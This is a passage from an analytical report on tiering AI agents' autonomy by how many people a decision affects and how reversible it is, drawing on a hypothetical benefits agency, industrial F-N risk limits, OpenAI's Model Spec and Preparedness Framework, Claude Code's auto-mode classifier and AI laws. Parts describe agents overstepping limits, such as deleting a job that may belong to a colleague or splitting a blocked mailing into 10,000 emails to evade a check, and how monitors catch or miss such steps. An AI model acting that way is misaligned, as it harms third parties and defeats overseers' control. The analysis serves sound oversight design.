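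Finding the 1,000 may be hard, because they are scattered among 100,000 decisions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep a memory between tasks, found that rollback was the rarest capability in the systems it covered, and that even fewer could undo effects outside the system. Few systems record which decisions relied on which piece of stored information, so if that information later turns out to be false, the operator has "no bounded set of decisions to repair". The agency can avoid this by logging the model version, rule and data behind each denial when the AI makes it, since it can't reconstruct the log later.

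A decision is therefore reversible in practice only if a mistake can be detected and repaired within the window. If the window is eight weeks and repair takes four, the agency has four weeks to notice. An annual audit wouldn't meet that limit, however easy each denial is to reverse.

### How often agents take irreversible actions

Irreversible actions appear to be rare, according to the largest published count. That count, in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), used a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, through which customers build their own agents. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as reading a file or sending an email.

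Anthropic's model Claude rated each call's risk from 1 (an error would have no consequences) to 10 (an error could cause substantial harm). It also rated autonomy from 1 (following explicit instructions) to 10 (operating independently). The researchers set no fixed criteria for each score, so the scores are better for comparing actions than for judging any one alone. They then grouped similar calls and averaged the scores. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while trading cryptocurrency for profit scored 2.2 for risk and 7.7 for autonomy.

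Only 0.8% of the calls, about 8,000 in the sample, appeared irreversible. About 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions.

These are shares of calls, which can differ greatly from shares of decisions. Suppose the benefits agency's AI makes 125 calls to handle a claim, reading payslips, looking up rules, drafting an assessment and finally sending a denial letter. If only the letter is irreversible, 0.8% of the calls are irreversible, but every denied claim includes an irreversible call. Long tasks also count for more in the sample, and nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where agents repeatedly edit the same files.

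Rating each call separately also misses harm that builds up over several steps. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) found that a model judging agents' steps one at a time caught only 52.6% of the runs that ended in a safety violation and wrongly flagged 38.2% of the safe ones.

Having a model do the rating adds further uncertainty. Privacy rules kept Anthropic's researchers from inspecting the data by hand, though they validated the ratings against internal data where they could. Those checks showed that Claude sometimes reported human involvement when there was none, so Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as an upper bound. But a customer's staff may review an agent's work at a later stage that Claude had no access to. Claude also couldn't distinguish real actions from simulated ones, and Anthropic believes that many of the riskiest calls were security tests.

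The 0.8% also depends on what counts as irreversible. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer. Waghmare and Sufi would agree, because the recipient can't unread it. Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable, since the sender can follow it with a correction. Safin and Balta treat emails as reversible in a public office where an AI forwards documents to the responsible unit, partly because recipients can catch a misdirected one. Each classification fits its setting, but a denial letter probably needs one of the stricter ones, because the applicant may act on it before a correction arrives.

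*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) estimates from downloads of publicly available agent tools that tools that change something, for example by editing files or sending emails, rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Many of these changes are easy to undo, but harmless reading, which helps keep the irreversible fraction of actions low, makes up a shrinking share of use.

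## Whether wide effects should lower an AI's autonomy

After the benefits agency has counted the people a decision affects and rated how hard the effects are to undo, it has to decide how much the count should matter. A natural starting point is expected harm, which is the probability of error multiplied by the number of people affected and the severity for each person.

Suppose the AI proposes a rule change for 10,000 claimants, with a 1% chance that the change is wrong and stops all their payments. On average, 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 people wrongly lose their payments. If the AI instead decides 10,000 claims separately, each with a 1% chance of wrongly stopping one person's payments, the average is 0.01 people per decision and again 100 in total.

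If the error rates and severity are equal, the expected harm is the same. An agency that requires approval for the rule change but lets the AI decide the claims alone therefore needs another reason for treating them differently.

One reason to lower an AI's autonomy over wide decisions is that people can review them in less time per person affected. If a caseworker needs ten minutes per claim, checking 10,000 claims takes about 1,670 hours. An official who spends a 40-hour week reviewing a single rule change can address the same expected harm in about a fortieth of that time. Reviewing the wide decision is therefore a better use of scarce staff time, provided the official actually catches errors, though this doesn't make the harm from it any worse.

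### Repairing harm and learning from errors

The comparison holds severity fixed, but severity can rise with the number of people affected. Suppose staff can reopen and pay 500 wrongly stopped claims a week, and claimants again have eight weeks before they risk eviction. The separate decisions produce about 100 errors, which staff can repair in a day once they find them. If the rule change is wrong, it stops 10,000 payments at once. Even if the agency notices immediately, staff can repair only 4,000 within eight weeks, and the other 6,000 people face eviction. The rule change has a 1% chance of being wrong, so it exposes 60 people to eviction on average, while the separate decisions expose almost nobody.

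On this argument, the number of people affected starts to matter at 4,000, the most whose payments the agency can correct in time. That figure depends on how the agency makes corrections. Sometimes a single correction can fix a mistake for everyone, and if the agency could restore every payment with one command, it would have much less reason to treat a decision affecting 10,000 people differently from one affecting 100.

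Separate decisions also give the agency time to find and correct errors. At 2,000 claims a day, the AI takes five days to decide 10,000. If an auditor finds the cause of the errors after the first day, the AI has wronged about 20 people instead of 100. The rule change affects everyone before the first result comes in, unless the agency tries it on a small group first. But 10,000 missing payments on one morning are hard to overlook, while 20 wrong denials a day can go unnoticed for months. The extra time is therefore a reason to favour narrow decisions only if someone is looking for scattered errors.

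### Two tax cases from Denver

Decisions that affect many people also raise a question of legitimacy, meaning whether those people have reason to accept a decision as properly made even if they dislike it. American constitutional law has long treated decisions about a few people differently from rules for many, as two tax disputes in Denver illustrate.

In the first, the city paved a street and charged the cost to the owners of the lots along it. It invited written objections and promised to hear them. Several owners objected, but the council met without telling them and confirmed the charges. The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Londoner v. City and County of Denver* (1908), held that the owners had a right to be heard before the tax became "irrevocably fixed". Besides filing written complaints, they had to be allowed to argue their case, however briefly, and to offer proof, however informal. The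 Court accepted that the city could order the paving without such a hearing, because that step didn't fix what anyone owed.

The second dispute began when two state boards raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40%. A company that owned real estate there complained that it had been given no chance to object. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the complaint in *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization of Colorado* (1915). Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, who had dissented in the paving case, wrote that when a rule applies to more than a few people, they can't all have a direct voice in adopting it. He wrote that what protects them instead is "their power, immediate or remote, over those who make the rule". Holmes distinguished the paving case because it involved relatively few owners, each affected on individual grounds.

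By analogy, the fruit picker should be able to contest how the AI read her own payslips, but nobody owes her a personal hearing on whether the agency should average incomes. Her protection against a bad averaging rule is that she can vote, or complain to a representative who can question the minister. If the AI adopts the rule alone and no official answers for it, she has neither a hearing nor that protection. This is a reason to keep a person in charge of rules that affect many people, even if the AI's rules would be better on average.

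The argument supports limiting an AI's authority to make general rules more than it supports limiting how many people its decisions affect. Holmes mentioned both the small number of owners and the individual grounds, and the two usually go together. But a rule about 30 claimants with a rare illness is general even though it affects few people, and 10,000 denials can each depend on one person's wages. Each of those 10,000 people has individual facts to contest, however many others are in the same position. Signing off on a decision also isn't enough to make someone accountable for it. The ministers who approved Robodebt could not properly answer for averaging, because the proposal they approved didn't mention it.

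### How industrial safety limits large accidents

Safety regulators have put numbers on the extra weight that a large accident might deserve. They use a limit of this form:

F(N) = C / N^a

F(N) is the highest yearly frequency they allow for accidents that kill N or more people. C is the allowed frequency for accidents that kill at least one person, and *a* sets how steeply the limit falls as the number of deaths rises. Accidents that kill ten times as many people may happen a tenth as often if *a* = 1, and only a hundredth as often if *a* = 2.

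The case *a* = 1 matches the expected-harm comparison. Risk consultant Niels Peter Høj shows in *F-N Criterion lines* that frequency times deaths is the same at every point on this line. *Safety Standards*, a textbook chapter from the Dutch university TU Delft, accordingly calls *a* = 1 risk neutral and *a* = 2 risk averse. It gives the Dutch criterion for a single hazardous installation, such as a chemical plant, as C = 0.001 and *a* = 2.

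The British criterion comes from *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001 by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. It treats the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE based this limit on the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. A single point doesn't determine a line, but HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which advised inspectors of major-hazard sites until HSE withdrew it, drew one through that point with *a* = 1, which makes C = 0.01.

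| Deaths in one accident | Dutch limit, *a* = 2 | British limit, *a* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 1 in 1,000 years | 1 in 100 years |
| 10 or more | 1 in 100,000 years | 1 in 1,000 years |
| 50 or more | 1 in 2.5 million years | 1 in 5,000 years |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10 million years | 1 in 10,000 years |

The British line allows an accident with 100 deaths a thousand times as often as the Dutch line does. But the lines have different legal roles, since HSE's marks the limit of what is tolerable at all and the Dutch one is a reference value. According to TU Delft, Dutch authorities must justify accepting a risk whether it falls above or below the line.

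Dutch practice has also been changing. *Impact van de omgevingswet op externe veiligheid*, from the Dutch public safety institute NIPV, describes how a new planning law replaces the test for group risk with zones for fire, explosion and toxic clouds. But the province of South Holland wrote the definition of group risk and its reference value into its own rules under that law, according to its *Een overzicht van de veranderingen tussen de huidige en toekomstige beleidsregels*. Its earlier rules had only referred to legislation for both.

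The choice of *a* would matter a great deal at the benefits agency. Suppose the agency tolerates one wrong rule a year that stops payments for 100 or more people, and the AI changes ten rules a year, each affecting 10,000 people.

| | *a* = 1 | *a* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors allowed that affect 10,000 or more | 1 in 100 years | 1 in 10,000 years |
| Highest chance of error per rule change | 0.1% | 0.001% |
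| Error-free trials needed to show this with 95% confidence | about 3,000 | about 300,000 |

At ten changes a year, the agency could never collect the evidence that *a* = 2 requires, and would struggle even with *a* = 1. Officials couldn't prove such a record either, so a limit with *a* = 2 would in effect prohibit anyone from making wide decisions.

### Criticism of the steeper limit

TU Delft explains *a* = 2 by public aversion to accidents with many deaths. People may regard 1,000 deaths in one explosion as worse than 1,000 deaths in separate traffic accidents. But the limit can favour the plant with more expected deaths. A plant with a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of killing one person just meets the Dutch limit. A plant with a 1 in a million yearly chance of killing 100 people exceeds the limit tenfold, although its expected number of deaths is ten times lower.

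In its guidance for inspectors, HSE noted that research had questioned using an explicit mathematical formula to give large accidents extra weight, and it preferred to use the expected number of deaths. But HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* cites legal guidance that judgments about whether a safety measure costs too much should reflect the risk of many people dying at once. Large accidents can therefore get extra weight in judgments about cost, without a fixed exponent.

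A deeper criticism applies to *a* = 1 as well. Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, argued that such limits can give unreasonable and inconsistent verdicts. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, set out a counterexample with the limit F(N) = 1/N:

1. One system has an accident that kills 10 people once in ten years on average. Its frequency of 0.1 is exactly at the limit.
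2. Another has an accident that kills 100 people once in a hundred years. Its frequency of 0.01 is also exactly at the limit.
3. Assessed as one system, they get the sum of the two limits, 2/N. For 10 or more deaths the combined frequency is 0.11 and the limit is 0.2, so the system reaches only 55% of what the limit allows. For 100 or more deaths it reaches 50%.

Two barely tolerable systems thus become comfortably tolerable when someone assesses them together, though neither has become safer. The agency would have the same problem if it could choose whether to assess two threshold changes separately or together. Using expected harm avoids this problem, because the expected harm of the two changes together is the sum of their separate expected harms.

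Evans and Verlander recommend minimising expected disutility, meaning average harm. An agency that follows them can still count a large error as worse than many small ones if it can name the additional harm, such as the exposure of 60 people to eviction. HSE warned that its criterion might not suit a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium, so a benefits agency has little reason to copy either country's exponent.

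### Whether slight harms to many add up

Calculating expected harm involves adding up harms across people, and some philosophers reject this. In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), John Taurek imagined a supply of a drug that could save either one person who needs all of it or five people who need a fifth each. Taurek would toss a coin to give all six an even chance. He argued that no one suffers the sum of five deaths, and that each of the five would lose no more than the person who needs the whole supply. On this view, the number of people a decision affects is no reason to put it in a stricter tier.

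Few people accept the coin toss. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon argues that numbers matter when the harms are similarly grave, so if rescuers can save either one person or two, the second life breaks the tie. But he holds that slight harms to many people don't add up to outweigh a grave harm to one. In his example, equipment has fallen on a man in a television station's transmitter room and is giving him painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon concludes that they should do so at once, however many people are watching. By the same reasoning, an unclear letter that wastes ten minutes for each of 400,000 claimants, or about 67,000 hours in all, wouldn't outweigh one family's eviction.

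Alastair Norcross had already defended adding up harms and benefits across people in *Comparing Harms* (1997). A lower speed limit would save lives, but most people accept a higher one because it is convenient for many drivers, so they already let small benefits to many outweigh some deaths. The agency makes a similar trade when it pays claims promptly instead of checking each one until no risk of error remains. A defender of Scanlon can answer that a slight risk shared by everyone who benefits differs from a grave harm to a known person. That answer works less well for claimants whose irregular earnings put them at much higher risk than others.

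Neither Scanlon nor Norcross would treat an eviction as minor just because it affects only one family, so the agency needs a test of severity that a decision affecting one family can meet. They would disagree about the unclear letter. Scanlon's view gives no reason to put it in the same tier as an eviction, however many people read it, while Norcross's view could justify doing so if enough people did.

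### If the AI makes fewer mistakes than the person

Taking a decision away from whoever makes it best also does more harm when the decision affects more people. Suppose the AI gets 1% of rule changes wrong and an official gets 3% wrong. Giving the official a decision about 10,000 people then wrongs 200 more people on average. If the error rates are the same for a single denial, giving it to a caseworker wrongs only 0.02 more people on average. So if the AI is more accurate, a rule that restricts it most on wide decisions does the most harm on those decisions.

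One reply is that approval needn't replace the AI's judgement. The official can check the AI's proposal, which helps or harms depending on two kinds of mistake:

gain from approval = people affected × (harm prevented per person − harm caused per person) − cost of the check

Suppose the official catches half of the AI's errors but also blocks some correct proposals, and that a wrong block hurts each person as much as a wrong rule. Catching those errors prevents an average of 0.005 wrongs per person. If the official blocks 1 in 1,000 correct proposals, the blocks cause about 0.001 wrongs per person, so the check does more good than harm. At that rate, if the burden of running the check is as bad as wronging two people, the check is worthwhile for decisions that affect more than about 500 people. But if the official blocks 1 in 100 correct proposals, the blocks cause 0.0099 wrongs per person,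 and a decision about 10,000 people wrongs an average of 49 more of them than it would without the check.

When a decision affects more people, a good check on it is more valuable and a bad one is more damaging. The agency therefore has to measure how well its officials judge the decisions they approve, since it can't infer this from the number of people affected.

Evidence that the AI is more accurate is also likely to be scarcest for wide decisions. The agency can build a large record within weeks from 2,000 claims a day, but with ten rule changes a year, a year without errors shows with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 26%. The agency can learn more by running proposed rules on old cases, but those cases don't show how fraudsters will respond to a new threshold.

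Accuracy doesn't settle every part of a wide decision, either. To set a fraud threshold, someone has to choose how many honest claimants the agency may investigate for each fraudster it catches. A more accurate AI can better predict how many of each a threshold would flag, but the acceptable ratio is a policy choice, and Holmes's argument gives claimants a reason to want that choice made by someone who answers to them.

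### When breadth is a good guide

Breadth works best as a proxy when an error would reach everyone before anyone could react, when it would harm more people than the agency can help in time, and when the decisions under comparison are about equally severe. It works better still when the decision sets a rule that no claimant can contest individually. If these conditions fail, the number of people can point the wrong way:

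| Decision | People affected | How well breadth guides the choice of tier |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt a new fraud threshold | 400,000 | Well, because a mistake could stop more payments than staff can restore in time |
| Change the typeface of letters | 400,000 | Badly, because the effect on each person is negligible |
| Stop a family's only income | 4 | Badly, because the harm is grave |
| Halt a mailing that gives a wrong deadline | 10,000 | Badly, because waiting for approval lets the wrong letters go out |

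Doing nothing can also affect many people, as with the halted mailing. The agency could let the AI pause a mailing without approval but require approval to resume it, since a short pause does little harm and a wrong deadline could cause people to lose their benefits.

The number of people each decision affects is also a misleading measure when an AI repeats a narrow decision many times. TU Delft gives the example of a car with a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of a fatal technical failure. With 1,000 such cars, one person dies per century on average. With 10 million, 100 people die each year, although the size of each accident and the risk to each driver are unchanged. A limit on the size of each accident would not account for this increase, just as a limit on how many people each denial affects would not account for an AI denying ten times as many claims.

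## How AI developers and frontier AI laws set their tiers

AI developers limit their systems in two ways. They write rules for single actions, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and they set safeguards for whole models according to what each model could do or help someone do. OpenAI keeps these in different documents. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), its Preparedness Framework deals with risks from the most advanced capabilities, while its Model Spec describes how models should behave across a wide range of situations. Both apply to a model that a benefits agency buys from OpenAI, but the agency still has to decide whether the AI may change the fraud threshold.

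### An agreed scope for each task

In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) required an agent and its user to share a clear "scope of autonomy". The scope settles four things:

- which sub-goals the agent may pursue
- which side effects are acceptable, such as money spent or data opened, and how to trade them off
- when the agent must pause for clarification or approval
- when it must stop altogether until someone confirms a new scope

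Sometimes the product sets the scope. For example, a coding tool with automatic edits switched on lets the agent change code directly. In other cases, the agent proposes the scope. In OpenAI's example, a user tells the agent to book everything for a business trip to London. Before booking, the agent lists the flights, hotel nights and transfers, suggests a total budget of $4,000 and a limit of 24 hours, and asks whether that is right. After the user agrees, the agent can make the bookings without asking about each one.

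The agent must stay within the scope even if a step outside it would serve the user better, though it can ask for a wider scope. Any agents it delegates to must stay within the same scope and obey requests to stop. OpenAI also warned against scopes that are too narrow, because users who have to confirm trivial actions may get used to confirming everything.

OpenAI suggested recording the scope in a form that software can check. With invented entries, the benefits agency's record might look like this:

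| Field | Entry for the AI that decides claims |
|---|---|
| Permitted tools | Read payslips and tax records, write to claim files, send letters |
| Latest time | 5 p.m. today |
| Maximum cost | $50,000 in new payments |
| Limits on tools | Letters go only to the applicant whose file is open |
| Other details | Ask a caseworker about seasonal earnings, and leave all thresholds alone |

There is no field for the number of people affected. The agency could put a limit on that number in the last row, but only if someone thought of it. OpenAI advised keeping a scope's "breadth" small, but there the word means how much the agent may do, whereas here it means how many people are affected.

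The cost field is useful because it limits total spending. In the London example, fifty small bookings could use up the $4,000, just as one expensive flight could. A similar limit on the total number of people affected would stop an agent from sending 10,000 separate emails as well as from sending a single mailing to 10,000 addresses.

### Preferring steps that can be undone

Within the scope, the agent should keep side effects small, especially irreversible ones. OpenAI preferred steps the agent can easily reverse itself over steps the user would have to reverse. Before an irreversible step, the agent might save a backup, do a trial run, or write down what it is doing and how to repair the result. If a user asks it to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails, it should offer to show the list of newsletters first and archive the emails instead of deleting them.

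OpenAI describes these considerations as a rubric for grey areas, which the agent weighs against other aims such as finishing the task quickly. Two agents that follow the same rubric could therefore treat the same denial letter differently.

Under the guidance, the agent should prefer approaches that cause little disruption to both the user and "non-users", which would include the agency's claimants. But the guidance doesn't distinguish between disrupting one non-user and disrupting 400,000.

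OpenAI has since published newer versions of the Model Spec, the latest on 29 October 2026. That version is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that minimising harm includes accounting for foreseeable consequences, and that care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. Both values direct attention to people outside the conversation, but neither is a measure of how many people are affected.

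*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI moved the control of side effects from "root" level to "user" level. Users can now override the rule with an explicit instruction, which neither they nor developers could do when it was at root level. According to an AI model that Mowshowitz consulted, the move changed little in practice, given what users could already do, but Mowshowitz still regretted it.

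The move may matter more when the people affected aren't the users. In the London example, the person who accepts the side effects also bears them. At the benefits agency, a staff member is the user, but the side effects fall on claimants, who have no say in the instruction. The agency would need its own rule about which staff may tell the AI to accept wider side effects.

Mowshowitz also found a new note that the model should not get around restrictions through delegation or indirect action. An agent that responds to a blocked mailing by sending 10,000 separate emails would be breaking this rule, but an agent that sends them separately because its email tool accepts one address at a time would not, since it never encountered the restriction.

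A model can also fail to follow the Spec. OpenAI usually writes it up to three months ahead of how its models actually behave, and admits that training can't cover every situation. Choosing a well-trained model makes an unwanted threshold change less likely, but the agency can rule one out only by denying the model permission to save the setting.

### How Claude Code's auto mode sorts actions

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users to approve each command or file change, and they accepted 93% of the requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an alternative in which a separate AI model, called a classifier, approves or blocks actions in the user's place. Auto mode began as an option and became a default in August 2026, so its rules now apply even to users who never chose them.

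An action can pass through up to three stages:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as file search, run immediately. So do actions that the user has chosen always to allow, but auto mode suspends very broad permissions, such as one to run any command, because they would let the most dangerous actions skip the later checks.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run immediately. Developers can review them afterwards through version control, software that keeps a history of changes.
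3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including commands, web requests and changes outside the folder. A fast filter errs on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the classifier examines the action again and reasons about it before deciding.

The stages are ordered roughly by how easily actions can be reversed. The first mostly covers actions with nothing to undo, the second covers edits that are easy to undo, and the third covers actions whose effects could be worse or less clear. The order does not depend on how many people an action affects.

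At the third stage, the classifier applies more than twenty default rules, which Anthropic puts into four groups:

- Destroying data or sending it outside, for example by deleting cloud storage in bulk.
- Weakening security, for example by switching off logs or changing the agent's own permissions.
- Trusting something without good reason, such as code from an outside source or a password the agent happened to find.
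- Bypassing review or affecting others, for example by releasing software to its users or changing a shared resource.

The last group explicitly involves other people. In an example Anthropic adapted from its own incident log, a user said "cancel my job", meaning a task running on shared computers. The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to a colleague.

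The test is whether something is shared or belongs to someone else, a yes-or-no question. This suits software work, where a computer system usually records who started a job, and the classifier doesn't have to estimate how many people an action would affect. But the rule treats a resource shared by two colleagues the same as one that serves 400,000 claimants. At the benefits agency, almost everything the AI handles concerns someone else, so a strict version of the rule would block both a single denial and a new threshold.

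The classifier also checks whether the user authorised the action. A request to "clean up my branches" (separate lines of work on the code) doesn't authorise the agent to delete them in bulk. In most of the failures Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated a vague remark as consent to the action's full effect. At the benefits agency, the same mistake would be treating a director's request to "sort out the fraud settings" as approval for a particular threshold.

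Parts of the classifier's design make it harder for an agent to disguise an action that affects many people. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to argue for approval. It evaluates a chain of joined commands as one action, and if the agent writes and runs a script, it evaluates what the script would do. The classifier would therefore evaluate the whole effect of a script that emails 10,000 claimants at once. If the agent sent the emails with 10,000 separate commands, the classifier would evaluate them one at a time, though with access to the earlier commands.

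Auto mode keeps one running total, which counts only the actions its classifier blocks. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent stops and a person takes over, or the program ends if nobody is there to ask. This limit catches an agent that keeps trying to do something forbidden, but it wouldn't catch one whose permitted actions add up to a large effect.

Organisations can edit auto mode's block rules, so the agency could add a rule blocking messages to more than 500 people. Anthropic doesn't offer auto mode as a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. In its test on a small set of real cases in which the agent had gone too far, auto mode missed 17%.

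### Tiers for whole models

Developers also have to decide whether a model is safe to release at all. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), in the version of April 2025, is concerned with severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

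- **Plausible:** someone can identify a path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests can closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could reach the size in the definition.
- **Net new:** the outcome wasn't possible at that scale, at that cost or for that kind of attacker with the tools of about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can repair it.

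A harm meets the last criterion if it is immediate or if no feasible remedy exists. A cyberattack that shuts down many hospitals could meet it because patients suffer immediately, even if engineers can restore the computers within a week. A harm that builds up over months and could feasibly be repaired fails the criterion, however large it becomes. OpenAI doesn't specify whether a remedy counts as feasible if nobody notices the harm in time, although late detection can make a repairable harm permanent.

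Three areas met all five criteria. In each of them, OpenAI set two thresholds, summarised here:

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the work on a threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyberattacks | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack |
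| AI self-improvement | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a skilled mid-career engineer would | Fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

A model that reaches the High tier needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches the Critical tier also needs them during development, and OpenAI committed to halting further development until it had specified those safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process.

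These tiers apply to the model as a whole, whatever task it performs. The benefits agency's AI would have the same rating whether it was reading one payslip or changing the threshold for everyone. A low rating would also give the agency little reassurance, because a model that is no help to an attacker can still misread payslips.

OpenAI's definition of severe harm ties the number of people affected to how badly each person suffers. Thousands of deaths or grave injuries would qualify. If 400,000 people each missed two weeks of payments, the harm could qualify only as economic damage. At $400 a week, the missed payments would total $320 million, and the threshold is hundreds of times higher. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers many lesser harms.

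Other developers have taken a similar approach. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of catastrophe, and set safeguards according to what a model could do. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels" for the same purpose. In September 2025 the company added a level for models that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale over the course of their interactions with the model. This level comes closer to covering small repeated effects, because no single conversation has to do much damage.

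### What the laws count

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, uses much lower figures. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model (one trained with a very large amount of computing power) will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon, carries out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

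California's law lets companies set their own tiers. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and they may use several thresholds. An incident that killed 60 people could meet California's definition of catastrophic risk but fall far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm, so a developer can't comply by relying on OpenAI's higher threshold alone.

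New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries. The amended version closely follows California's definition, including its threshold of more than 50 people and its requirement of a single incident.

Neither law treats reversibility as a separate condition. Deaths and many serious injuries are irreversible, but a property loss counts whether or not it can be reversed. The laws also don't regulate how much autonomy an agent has over ordinary decisions. Human oversight is part of the definition only for cyberattacks and crimes, which must occur without it to count.

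### Harm made up of many small decisions

Suppose the benefits agency's AI wrongly denies 1% of the claims it decides. At 2,000 claims a day, that is 20 wrongful denials a day, or 5,000 in a year of 250 working days. If each of those applicants loses $5,000, together they lose $25 million.

The rules for single actions would probably let this happen. Each denial is within the agreed scope, affects one household and looks reversible, as a caseworker can reopen the claim. An agent that followed the Model Spec perfectly could still send all 5,000 letters, because it would believe each denial was correct. A classifier like the one in auto mode would find that the agency had authorised the AI to decide claims.

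The rules for whole models wouldn't cover this case either. The loss is a fortieth of California's $1 billion threshold, and even a loss that large might not count, because it would come from thousands of separate decisions and involve no weapon, crime or loss of control. The case also wouldn't meet OpenAI's criteria, since the harm grows slowly and the agency could repair much of it.

Whether Robodebt would reach California's figure of US$1 billion depends on what counts as one incident. The Australian government repaid or cancelled about A$2.5 billion in debts, which is well over that figure if the adoption of income averaging was a single incident. If each debt was a separate incident, there were hundreds of thousands of them, none close to the figure. The California law wouldn't have applied in either case, because the scheme used no frontier model and did none of the three things the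 law lists. The scheme would also have failed OpenAI's "net new" criterion, since a government could average incomes long before 2021.

Developers take some account of harm that accumulates. In cybersecurity, OpenAI worries that a model at the High level could increase the volume of existing attacks, each of which might be ordinary. Google DeepMind's level for manipulation also covers effects that build up over many conversations. But these thresholds mostly concern someone who misuses a model, or a model that acts against its developer's wishes, and the benefits agency's errors can happen without either.

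Laws that regulate particular uses of AI fill part of this gap. Under the EU AI Act, a system is high-risk if public authorities use it to judge whether people qualify for essential benefits, however powerful the underlying model is. The agency's system would therefore be high-risk. But that category applies to the whole system, so the agency would still have to decide which of the AI's decisions need approval and how many errors it can tolerate in total.

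### Loosening oversight as evidence builds up

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, an international statement on AI safety research, includes a principle closer to what the agency needs. Under this principle, oversight should match the risk and reversibility of an AI's actions, and can loosen as the AI proves reliable. This answers the objection that a rule based only on breadth and reversibility restricts an excellent AI as much as a poor one.

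The principle is easier to apply to case decisions than to rule decisions, because the benefits agency can check thousands of denials within weeks but sees only about ten rule changes a year. Reliability on denials is also weak evidence of reliability on thresholds, because reading a payslip and predicting how fraudsters will respond require different skills. The agency should therefore loosen oversight separately for each type of decision.

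A good record also becomes less informative when the agency adopts a new model version, because the denials it has already checked came from the old one. The new version may be better on average and still misread a kind of payslip that the old version handled correctly. A cautious agency would restore some of the checks after each release and remove them as new results came in.

The TrustX framework of 2026 uses a scoring form to assign risk tiers, and is one of the few schemes that score breadth directly, which it calls "blast radius". A top score on any one factor puts an agent in the high-risk tier, so a low-risk score for reversibility can't offset a top score for blast radius.

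The form's blast radius score still depends on what the scorer counts. Someone who considers one denial at a time might give the agency's AI the lowest score, since each denial affects a single applicant, while someone who considers a year of denials would give it the highest. The agency could avoid this disagreement by fixing the period before anyone fills in the form and recording both the number of people one decision affects and the number affected by all decisions of that type during that period.

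The table compares what each scheme measures. For the Singapore Consensus it covers only the oversight principle.

| Scheme | Severity | Breadth | Reversibility | Capability | Totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec, October 2025 | In general terms | Mentions non-users but doesn't count them | Yes | No | Money and time within one scope |
| Anthropic's auto mode | Through its block rules | Asks whether something is shared or someone else's | Yes | No | Blocked actions only |
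| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Death, grave injury or economic damage | Thousands of people | Only if the harm isn't immediate | Yes | Partly, through the volume of cyberattacks |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Death, serious injury or property loss | More than 50 people | No | Through thresholds that developers set | Only within a single incident |
| Singapore Consensus | As part of risk | As part of risk | Yes | Through proven reliability | No |

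## What medical device classes measure

Regulators have sorted medical devices into risk classes for fifty years, much longer than AI developers have had tiers. Their schemes also cover software that detects disease or recommends treatment, in some cases with no doctor involved. These schemes are a useful comparison for the benefits agency because the number of patients barely affects a device's class.

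### US classes

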